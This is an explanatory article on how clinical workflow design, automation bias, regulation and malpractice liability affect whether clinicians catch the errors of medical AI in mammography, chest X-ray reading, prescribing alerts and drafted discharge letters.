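# How clinical workflow determines which AI errors clinicians catch

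## What clinicians are asked to check and how errors slip through

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read medical images, warn about unsafe prescriptions, and draft notes and letters. These systems make mistakes, and hospitals, regulators and developers commonly rely on a clinician (a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or other health professional) to notice and correct them before they cause harm. This is called human oversight. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, says this arrangement changes clinicians' role. Clinicians who used to make the diagnosis or write the letter now review the AI's version, and each becomes "the final filter". The agency adds that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers.

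Clinicians can use an accurate AI system and still gain little from it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed trials of physicians working with and without AI. In one trial, physicians who could consult GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for the model alone.

Which AI errors clinicians catch depends largely on the workflow, meaning what they see, when, and in what form. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (Bani, 2026), a review of AI in cancer pathology, calls workflow configuration "part of the intervention". The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which covers software that marks suspicious areas on images, lists the timing, size, shape and number of the marks among the factors that may affect clinicians' performance. The central measure of human oversight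 is the catch rate, the share of an AI system's errors that clinicians correct in a given workflow.

### Where the AI's output meets the clinician

A hypothetical 61-year-old woman with a small, undetected breast cancer attends routine screening and has a mammogram, a set of X-ray images of the breasts. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they don't recall this woman, they have missed her cancer, which is called a false negative. Recalling a woman who does not have breast cancer is called a false positive.

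AI software can sort mammograms before any radiologist opens them. Some of this software only changes the order in which radiologists read them. Under the US rule for such software, reproduced by FindLaw, it may notify clinicians about urgent images but may not mark the images or remove a case from the queue. If it fails to flag a cancer, a radiologist still reads that mammogram in its normal turn, without anyone having to intervene.

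Researchers have also tested a more drastic kind of sorting, mostly in simulations on past mammograms. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, describe designs in which the AI clears low-risk mammograms and no human reads them. These designs removed between 20% and 70% of examinations from the radiologists' queue. Women whose mammograms are cleared receive a normal result, so radiologists catch none of the cancers the AI misses unless the programme rechecks a sample of the cleared cases. In the less drastic Swedish MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and two read those with the highest AI risk scores.

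Some AI software circles or outlines areas of an image, and the radiologist sees these marks while reading it. In a 2020 Federal Register order, the FDA defined this software as a device to "direct the clinicians' attention to portions of a radiology image" and excluded sorting and diagnosis from its purpose. A mark doesn't trigger a recall by itself, so if the radiologist doesn't act on it, the patient is not called back. If the AI misses a cancer, no mark points to it, and the radiologist has to find it by searching the whole image.

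The AI's opinion can also come after the reading. *Computer Aided Detection* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues) describes the usual procedure for an older generation of mammography software. The radiologist interprets the images, then switches the tool on, looks for anything overlooked and revises the assessment if necessary. If the radiologist does nothing at that point, the first judgement stands. This is an AI-second workflow, in which the clinician sees the AI's answer only after recording a judgement. In an AI-first workflow, the clinician sees the answer before recording one. The main reason for preferring AI-second is anchoring, in which the first answer a clinician sees pulls their later judgement towards it. Recording a diagnosis before the AI's answer appears is one example of cognitive forcing, a step that makes the clinician think independently. However, clinicians may not follow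 this order in practice. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) points out that often nothing in the clinic stops a reader from looking at the image and the software's marks at the same time.

Terminology varies. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (2023), a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, uses "second reader" for an AI that the radiologist switches on after reading. More broadly, the term means a person or AI system that examines a case in addition to the first reader, and in breast screening that reader usually has an independent vote. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) tested AI in this role on 306,839 mammograms. The radiologist and the AI judge the same images separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if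 they disagree, a second radiologist reads the case. Arbitration, which breast screening units often call consensus discussion, is the discussion or third reading that settles a case when readers disagree.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes another version, in which the ordinary readers never see the AI's output. If they decide against recall but the AI flags the case for it, two or three senior readers review the mammogram with the suspicious regions shown. Both versions send only disagreements to arbitration, so nobody looks again when the radiologists and the AI all pass a mammogram as normal. Arbitration therefore cannot correct a double fault, which is a case that the clinician and the AI both get wrong.

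Suppose that a radiologist finds the cancer after all and the woman enters hospital for surgery. A junior doctor types her medicines into a prescribing system, and an alert warns that one of them is unsafe for her. In the simulated system used in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), the alert appeared once the user had entered the prescription. The user then had to remove the drug or override the alert and give a reason. An override is a clinician's decision to go against an alert or recommendation. Because the user must respond to this kind of alert, inaction matters mainly when the system fails to warn and the prescription goes through. Systems that warn too often create a different problem called alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond less to alerts as they receive many that are irrelevant or repeated.

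When the woman goes home, a language model drafts her discharge letter. The doctor starts from a complete text, and any wrong dose the doctor doesn't correct goes out under the doctor's signature. Leaving a draft unchanged accepts the AI's version, whereas ignoring an AI's marks or later opinion leaves the clinician's own judgement in place. AHRQ raises the possibility that clinicians who leave their notes to automated scribes remember less about the patient than if they had written the notes themselves, which would give them less to check a draft against.

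### What the clinician is looking for

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases correctly flagged, and specificity is the share of healthy cases correctly left unflagged. An AI system's output can be very hard to check even when both are high. If 200,000 women are screened and 1,000 of them have cancer, a system with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 900 of the women with cancer and 9,950 of the healthy ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that have the disease, is about 8%. The 100 cancers it misses are among 189,150 unflagged mammograms, roughly one in 1,900.

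A radiologist who checks the unflagged mammograms is looking for cancers that are almost never there. False flags make this problem worse because, as Alberdi and colleagues argue, when most marks are false, the absence of a mark is more informative to the reader than its presence. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) likewise reports that clinicians are most inclined to stop looking for evidence when the machine classifies a case as normal.

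Most of the early research on this kind of reliance comes from aviation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Alberdi and colleagues credit the phrase to a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, although Lyell and colleagues take their definition from a 1996 chapter by Mosier and Skitka. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no warning, such as missing a cancer that the system didn't mark. A commission error is acting on the system's wrong advice, such as withholding a safe drug after a false alert.

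In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half had a computer that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew the computer could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

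The computer gave no warning on six of the 100 events. Students who had the computer missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six events, the computer gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. But over all 100 events, students with the computer averaged more correct responses (88.67, compared with 83.68) because its advice was usually right.

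The students who worked without the computer provide the baseline for interpreting the omission result. People miss some events even without an aid, so only the misses above that baseline are induced errors, meaning errors that a person makes with the AI's output in view and would not have made without it.

### Three ways a check fails

Clinicians may miss an AI error because they don't check other information. Skitka tested whether this explained the commission errors by giving 70 other students a written scenario in which a flight computer indicated a problem with one engine and the gauges indicated a problem with the other. The students knew how reliable each source was. They generally followed the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight task had probably failed to consult the gauges, rather than reading them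 and discounting what they read. This inference is indirect, because the written scenario presented both readings together, which removed the effort of checking. But it is consistent with experiments cited by Lyell and colleagues, in which people who consulted less of the available information made more commission errors.

A clinician may also check the AI's output and still be unable to tell that it is wrong. Lyell and colleagues describe a "looking but not seeing" effect, in which people followed wrong advice after opening all the information they needed to reject it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that professional pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. In medicine, the abnormality may also be too faint to recognize, as when a careful radiologist cannot distinguish a cancer in dense breast tissue from normal tissue.

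Finally, a clinician may know that something is wrong but still defer to the tool. Alberdi and colleagues describe readers who noticed an ambiguous abnormality but took the lack of a mark from the tool as a reason not to recall the patient, even though the tool's makers had warned against using it this way.

These failures need different remedies. Requiring radiologists to examine the whole image helps if they have been skipping parts of it. It won't help them find a cancer too faint to see, and it does little when they have seen the abnormality but trust the software over their own judgment.

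### How often an AI miss stands

Strigini and colleagues treated the reader and the software as two parts of one system, in the way that engineers analyse a machine with a backup. They split the reader's misses into those that occur when the software has also missed the disease and those that occur when it has found it. The part that concerns oversight is the first, and it is a product of two probabilities:

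P(AI miss stands) = P(AI misses) × P(clinician misses, given that the AI missed and given the workflow)

The second factor is one minus the catch rate for misses. Replacing it with the clinician's ordinary miss rate can be badly misleading.

In an invented example, an AI misses 100 of 1,000 patients with a disease, and a clinician working alone misses 20% of all cases. If the two kinds of error were independent, the clinician would catch 80 of the 100 patients the AI missed and miss the other 20.

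If the cases the AI misses also tend to be hard for people, the clinician might miss half of them, leaving 50 of the AI's misses uncaught. The clinician is as skilled as before and still misses 200 of the 1,000 patients when working alone. This could happen if 100 of the patients have disease that is hard to see, and the AI misses 55 of these and 45 of the remaining 900, while the clinician misses 80% of the hard cases and about 13% of the rest. Even if neither influences the other, the clinician will miss 44 of the 55 and 6 of the 45, which makes 50.

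Strigini and colleagues express the gap as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(clinician misses alone) + covariance of the two miss probabilities across cases

In the example, the product is 0.02 and the covariance is 0.03, so shared difficulty accounts for more of the cases that both the clinician and the AI miss than independent errors do. The covariance can also be negative if the AI system is good at precisely the cases people find hard. Such a system would leave fewer than the 20 misses expected from independent errors, and could be worth having even if it were mediocre on everything else.

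The AI may also change the clinician's judgement. If the clinician is reassured when the AI flags nothing, they may search less or call a doubtful finding normal, and miss 75 of the 100. The catch rate is then 25%, and 25 of the 75 misses are induced errors.

Such an AI system might still do good overall. Suppose the AI misses 100 cases. Working alone, a clinician misses 50 of those cases and 150 of the cases that the AI finds, for a total of 200. With the AI, the clinician catches only 25% of the AI's misses instead of 50%, and so misses 75 of them. But if the AI's flags cut the other 150 misses to 50, total misses still fall to 125. A trial that reports only the total would show a benefit, and a hospital could not learn from it how often clinicians catch what the AI misses.

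The same reasoning affects which improvements to the software are worth making. Strigini and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 90% of cancers are easy and 10% are difficult. If the software missed a tenth as many easy cancers, the share of all cancers that readers miss would fall only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%. Readers in the example find most easy cancers whether or not the software marks them, but they miss 90% of the difficult cancers that the software misses and 40% of those it marks. These figures assume that readers behave the same way when the software improves, but Strigini and colleagues warn that people may become less attentive.

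### Telling shared difficulty from influence

Shared difficulty and influence have different remedies. A hospital can reduce shared difficulty by adding something that fails on different cases, such as another type of scan or an AI system with other weaknesses. Hiding the AI's answer until the clinician has decided would not help, because the clinician would have missed those cases anyway. Changing when or how the AI's output appears might reduce its influence and bring the 75 uncorrected misses back towards 50, though not to 20.

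An ordinary audit might show that a hospital's clinicians missed 75 of every 100 cases the AI missed, but it cannot show whether the cases were hard or clinicians overlooked them because the AI didn't flag them. To find out, the hospital needs to know how clinicians do on the same cases without the AI.

Alberdi and colleagues gave 20 experienced readers a set of mammograms along with the output of a detection tool, which had missed many of the cancers in the set. The readers did unexpectedly badly, especially on cancers the tool had not marked. The team's earlier work had shown that the tool tended to miss cancers that readers also miss unaided, so the set might just have been difficult. The team therefore gave the same mammograms to a comparable group without the tool. That group found more of the cancers, which suggests that the tool's output influenced the first group, beyond any effect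 of the cancers being hard to detect.

Lyell and colleagues asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients, each with one dangerous error in the list of requested drugs, and randomly assigned the patients to different versions of the prescribing system. The students missed 49.1% of the errors with no alert system, 8.3% with correct alerts, and 77.8% when the system failed to warn them. Random assignment makes the errors about equally hard in each version, so the rise from 49.1% to 77.8% is an effect of the system. The missing alert may not be the whole cause, because the failing version also raised a false alert about a safe drug, which could have drawn attention away from the dangerous one. The students were also new to prescribing, and experienced doctors might miss fewer errors without alerts.

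An AI tool could influence a radiologist's decision in ways that the record of the case doesn't show. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that radiologists who know they will see the tool's marks may require stronger evidence to recall a patient in their first reading, because they expect the tool to pick up anything important. If it then marks nothing, the first decision stands. An audit that counted how often radiologists changed their minds after seeing the AI's output would find no influence in these cases, even though the radiologists would have recalled some of those patients without the tool.

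## The view that the deciding clinician is the safeguard

Many doctors, ethicists and regulators hold that the clinician who makes the final decision is the best protection against an AI system's errors. They see an AI recommendation as one more piece of evidence, like a laboratory result, that the clinician must weigh against everything else known about the patient.

The clinician often has information the model doesn't have. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cloudy area on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. After pneumonia it is probably pus, but if the patient has no persistent cough, cancer becomes more likely. A model that receives only the image can't take the cough into account, but a clinician who is unsure can ask about it, listen to the patient's chest or order another test.

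The clinician also has the authority to refuse the recommendation and must answer for the result. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, treats this as an ethical commitment and cites a World Health Organization principle that humans should make the final decision. People who hold this view expect accountable clinicians to check the AI's advice, because a doctor who may have to justify a decision to a patient, a licensing board or a court has good reason to look closely at the advice behind it. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, points out that physicians have always been responsible for decisions that draw on tests, guidelines and software.

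### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need certification by an outside body. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable overseers to stay aware of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. A separate article requires hospitals to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

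These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 14, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

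Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't prescribe a workflow. A developer could comply whether clinicians see the AI's output before or after making their own assessment, and whether that output appears as marks on the image or a score beside it. The article also doesn't set a minimum share of AI errors that overseers must catch. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for diagnoses.

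A 2016 US law exempts some software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, software that gives clinicians recommendations must let them independently review the basis of each one, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. In its guidance on how the law applies to clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, its inputs, how its algorithm works and the evidence behind it. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so tools that mark mammograms remain medical devices even if clinicians can review the basis of their output.

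To qualify for the exemption, software must be intended to let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, but clinicians are not required to do so. Their ability to review the basis takes the place of the FDA's own examination of the product. The 2022 version of the agency's guidance excluded software for urgent decisions from the exemption, partly because people short of time are more prone to automation bias. But the guidance does not specify whether clinicians should reach their own judgement before seeing the recommendation, or whether the basis should appear beside it or several clicks away.

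Reviewing the basis for a language model's recommendation can take a lot of work. Ashoo divides the job into checking that the cited sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, that the model has interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows and suits the patient. A physician can follow a citation quickly, but the remaining checks may require reading the studies and rebuilding the argument, which removes much of the reason for using the AI.

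The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors. Its April 2024 policy, which Ashoo quotes, makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. Under the policy, physicians who cannot explain how a complex system arrived at its recommendation are still expected to interpret the output and justify their decisions. Their responsibility is the same whether they see the AI's answer before or after making a diagnosis, and the policy does not specify the order or how the answer should be displayed.

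Making the clinician responsible can also relieve other parties of liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer of a heart screening tool escaped liability in an Alabama wrongful-death case because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, called for laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. One of its examples is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, where the physician may have no way to verify the inputs. The clinician's wider knowledge is supposed to catch errors of this kind.

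### What radiologists know and how they use it

Agarwal and colleagues tested the value of that knowledge with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 past patients from Stanford's health system. The radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions: alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's predictions, and with both. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that used only the image and gave a probability for each abnormality. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the same probabilities and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

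Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the team compared the radiologists' answers with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists who saw both the image and the history. The main analysis covered two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

The team ran the experiment in three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists read 60 patients' cases each, 15 under each condition. In another, 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart to limit the effect of memory. In the third, another 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings showed how the AI's prediction changed each radiologist's opinion of the same case.

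Clinical history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the specialists' judgement by 4%. The AI's predictions did not significantly reduce the gap on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, since their probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's when they could see them.

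Gains and losses roughly cancel out in the average. The AI helped when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, and did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who would have been unsure without it, but those who would have been confident that nothing was there did worse with it.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines evidence according to the rules of probability. They worked in odds, meaning the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

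log odds after seeing the AI = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds before seeing the AI)

An ideal reasoner would have a b and a d of 1, and would count the AI's evidence only for what it adds to their own information. The radiologists' behaviour fitted a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, and reserve "automation bias" for giving the AI too much weight. The usual meaning of automation bias also covers searching the image less carefully, which a radiologist could do even while underweighting the AI's number.

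Underweighting alone can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who made only this mistake would adjust their assessment in the right direction but not far enough, and would never do worse with the AI than without it. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both came from the same X-ray. The team calls this error signal dependence neglect.

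Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and, knowing the patient's history, puts the chance of disease at 20%, while the AI puts it at 50%. If the AI's answer were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by nine, and a radiologist with the weights above would move from 20% to about 34%. But the AI's answer may be based on the same shadow, which the radiologist has already considered and largely dismissed. If only 15% of patients with this pair of answers have the disease, the radiologist should have lowered the estimate. In the experiment, treating the two judgements as independent pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and on average the AI made those assessments worse.

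The results support part of the case for relying on clinicians. Patient history improved their judgement. Among patients with the same AI prediction, they gave higher probabilities to those who had the abnormality than to those who didn't, so they had information the AI lacked. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists working alone outperformed it. A hospital that let the AI decide every case would lose this contribution.

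But the view also assumes that clinicians who see the AI's answer will combine it sensibly with what they know. When the AI's prediction was uncertain, these radiologists did worse with it than without it, and that is when a human check should be most valuable. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best arrangement would leave most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone. For cloudy areas in the lungs, even if missing one were extremely harmful, radiologists would take part in only 51% of cases, and in most of those they would not see the AI's prediction.

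The measured benefit of knowing the patient's history is small, and the comparison somewhat favours history because the specialists who set the standard had read it too. The benefit may also be temporary, since a hospital could give a newer model the patient's notes and test results. Being able to examine the patient again is an advantage that is harder to remove, but the experiment did not test it because the radiologists worked remotely from old records. The team also did not report a catch rate, which can't be worked out from overall accuracy.

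### Whether responsibility leads to closer checking

Agarwal and colleagues also offered some radiologists the chance of a $120 bonus for accurate answers, but this made no significant difference to the results. A modest bonus is a poor substitute for the threat of a lawsuit or of losing a licence, but those threats may give clinicians a reason to agree with the AI instead of checking it.

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. A radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain in one case and an abnormality in the chest in the other (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether jurors learned how often the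 AI was wrong.

In the brain case, where the radiologist missed a bleed, 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, and 50% did when the AI had missed the bleed too. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the figure rose to 72.9% when the AI had flagged the bleed. In the chest case, where the radiologist missed a lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged it. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rate. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, this information lowered the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

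Radiologists faced a version of this problem long before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it themselves and struggle to excuse the radiologist who missed it. Unlike an expert witness's later reading, an AI flag exists before the harm occurs, so the patient's lawyer can use it to show that the radiologist had a warning.

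Disagreeing with an AI also affects how people judge treatment decisions. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to assess a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice and harmed a patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts give great weight to the medical experts they appoint. In the scenario, a woman with ovarian cancer suffers harm after receiving a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

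When the AI had recommended the standard dose, US participants rated the doctor who accepted its advice 5.45 on average and the doctor who rejected it 4.74. When it had recommended a nonstandard dose, the ratings were about the same, at 5.16 for the doctor who accepted the advice and 5.03 for the doctor who rejected it. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law doesn't necessarily discourage doctors from using AI.

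The same ratings also show that doctors scored higher when the AI agreed with them. Among doctors who gave the standard dose, the one the AI agreed with scored 5.45 and the one who went against it scored 5.03. For the nonstandard dose, the scores were 5.16 and 4.74. The treatment and the harm to the patient were the same within each pair, so the AI's agreement added about 0.4 points. German physicians showed a clear difference only for the nonstandard dose, and German laypeople only for the standard one. All these ratings come from a single written scenario, without the competing experts or group deliberation of a trial.

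Workflow can change how jurors see the radiologist's responsibility. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which Bernstein and colleagues gave 282 mock jurors another version of the missed brain bleed case. In one workflow, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist who read once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read twice.

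The second radiologist formed an independent opinion and also spent more effort on the scan, so the experiment can't show which the jurors rewarded. It also can't show whether reading twice catches more bleeds, since the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. A hospital that adopted the second workflow could reduce its legal risk without reducing its errors. Bernstein said in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that practices would have to weigh the lower liability against the longer reading time.

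### Which errors clinicians have less reason to correct

Studies of mock jurors show the incentive but not how clinicians respond to it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested the response directly in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, though with only five radiologists. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in several sessions, with results that they believed came from AI programs. The researchers had made 12 of the results wrong. In one session they told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would not.

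When the AI wrongly reported an abnormality, radiologists recommended a follow-up scan in 86.0% of readings if the AI's result would stay on file and in 80.5% if it wouldn't. They had done so in 51.4% of readings without any AI result, so most of the increase came from seeing the AI's answer and little came from keeping it on file. When the AI wrongly reported an image as normal, radiologists missed 33.0% of the cancers if the result would stay on file and 26.7% if it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

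These radiologists knew they were in a study and could not be sued, so a real record might affect them more. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the images, and in one survey of breast imaging specialists, more than 52% said fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress.

Liability therefore discourages clinicians most from correcting false positives. A radiologist who rightly dismisses an AI's flag gains nothing legally, while one who wrongly dismisses it is in a worse legal position than if there had been no AI. Grayson Baird, who co-authored the liability experiments, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Accepting a false flag leads to another scan, and most of the harm falls on the patient, as anxiety and discomfort.

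A small change in willingness to dismiss flags could affect many people. In the earlier example of 200,000 screened women, the AI flags 9,950 who are healthy. If concern about the record led radiologists to accept five more of every 100 of these flags, they would recall about 500 more healthy women.

Liability works differently when the AI misses a disease. A radiologist who finds a cancer the AI overlooked also disagrees with it, but orders a test, so there is no missed diagnosis to sue over. Agreeing with the AI's wrong all-clear offers little legal protection, since half of the mock jurors still sided with the patient. Radiologists therefore have roughly the same legal reason to search for disease as they had before AI, but the AI gives them no additional reason to search an image it has labeled normal.

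Doctors have the least legal reason to reject an AI's treatment advice when it recommends standard care, because a doctor who rejects it and harms the patient has gone against both the AI and normal practice. Tacconelli and colleagues infer that, to reject such advice, a doctor would need to firmly believe that another treatment was significantly better. Some patients do need another treatment, for reasons the AI was never given. The doctor's knowledge of the patient matters most in these cases, but acting on it also carries the greatest legal risk.

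## The views that the check must be redesigned, reassigned or backed by monitoring

Some doctors and researchers doubt that the clinician making the decision is a reliable safeguard, but they disagree about what to do instead. One group would keep the clinician's check but change when clinicians see the AI's answer and what happens when they disagree with it. Another would divide the work so that a clinician and an AI no longer judge the same case. A third thinks no individual can stay vigilant enough and wants hospitals and developers to look for failures across many patients.

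### Judging first and examining disagreements

Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* starts from an eye-tracking study in which mammogram readers looked less often and for less time at cases containing cancer when the AI wrongly gave a reassuring result. Pesapane, a breast radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, concludes that trainees should form their own reading before opening the AI's output, and calls this the easiest protection against anchoring. Pesapane also recommends that trainees write a line each time they overrule the AI or it changes their decision. After a year, Pesapane argues, those notes would show where the tool fails on the department's own patients, which no published validation study can do. The notes would still omit every cancer that both the radiologist and the AI missed.

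A clinician who records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. If a radiologist decides to recall a woman and the AI then reports a normal mammogram, the disagreement is on record and someone has to resolve it. If the radiologist had seen the AI's answer first, they might have searched less and missed the abnormality, and there would have been no disagreement to record.

In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) apply the idea to language models, arguing that a second check reduces errors only if the checker fails on different cases. Physicians with burnout or fatigue report more major errors, and clinicians give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. Language models invent facts, go along with unsafe premises, and can change their answer when the same information appears in a different order. The clinician's weaknesses and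 the model's need not affect the same patients. But the benefit of a second check shrinks if the clinician defers to the model, or if the model echoes the clinician, as often happened in a trial by Everett and colleagues when the model answered second.

Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their judgement in every case before they see the model's answer. If the clinician and the model disagree, an independent second clinician would examine the case. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right, so reviewers would also look closely at rare or urgent cases and at answers whose citations don't support them. Before adopting a model, each hospital would measure how often the model and its clinicians err on the same patients.

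Redesigning the check so that clinicians judge each case before seeing the AI's answer works only if they can find the problem unaided. Judging first won't help them catch a cancer they can't see. They must also make a real judgement, though a hurried doctor could type a placeholder diagnosis to get to the AI's answer. Whoever settles a disagreement between the clinician and the AI has to be right more often than not. The hospital also has to pay for the clinicians' time, because the AI saves them little time if they work through every case first.

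The view would be hard to defend if clinicians who judged first caught no more AI errors than clinicians who saw the AI's answer from the start. Liu and colleagues' review of 52 clinical studies comes close to this result. According to the abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, clinicians gained more from AI when they saw its output alongside the case than when they judged first and saw it afterwards. But overall performance could improve even if clinicians caught fewer AI errors, because those who see a mostly correct answer early may accept more of the AI's good advice along with more of its mistakes.

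### Giving people and AI different work

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol think the problem is having radiologists and AI judge cases together. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, summarises their editorial in the journal *Radiology*. In the press release, Rajpurkar says radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves.

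The editorial describes three ways to separate the roles. The AI can prepare the patient's background from the medical record before the radiologist interprets the images. The radiologist can interpret the images and leave the AI to draft the report and suggest follow-up. Or the department can sort the cases, so that the AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* reports that Rajpurkar and Topol prefer sorting. For example, an AI might clear normal screening images and pass only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. They don't favour complete automation. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* mentions that Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company, which gives him a commercial interest in the field.

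Dividing the steps of a case between a radiologist and an AI changes what the radiologist has to check. A radiologist who relies on the AI's summary of the record has to notice if it omits an earlier cancer, and one who lets the AI write the report has to read it. If the hospital instead sorts whole cases and gives some to the AI alone, no radiologist checks those cases. The safety of those patients then depends on the sorting rule, and the hospital has to know in advance which cases the AI will manage better by itself.

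A hospital could test how it divides cases between clinicians and the AI by having clinicians review a sample of the AI's cases. If the clinicians corrected more serious errors than they introduced, the division would be harming patients.

In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors take the argument further. They expect AI alone to provide better care than physicians, including physicians who use AI, in five tasks: questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having a physician correct its errors will probably make the results worse.

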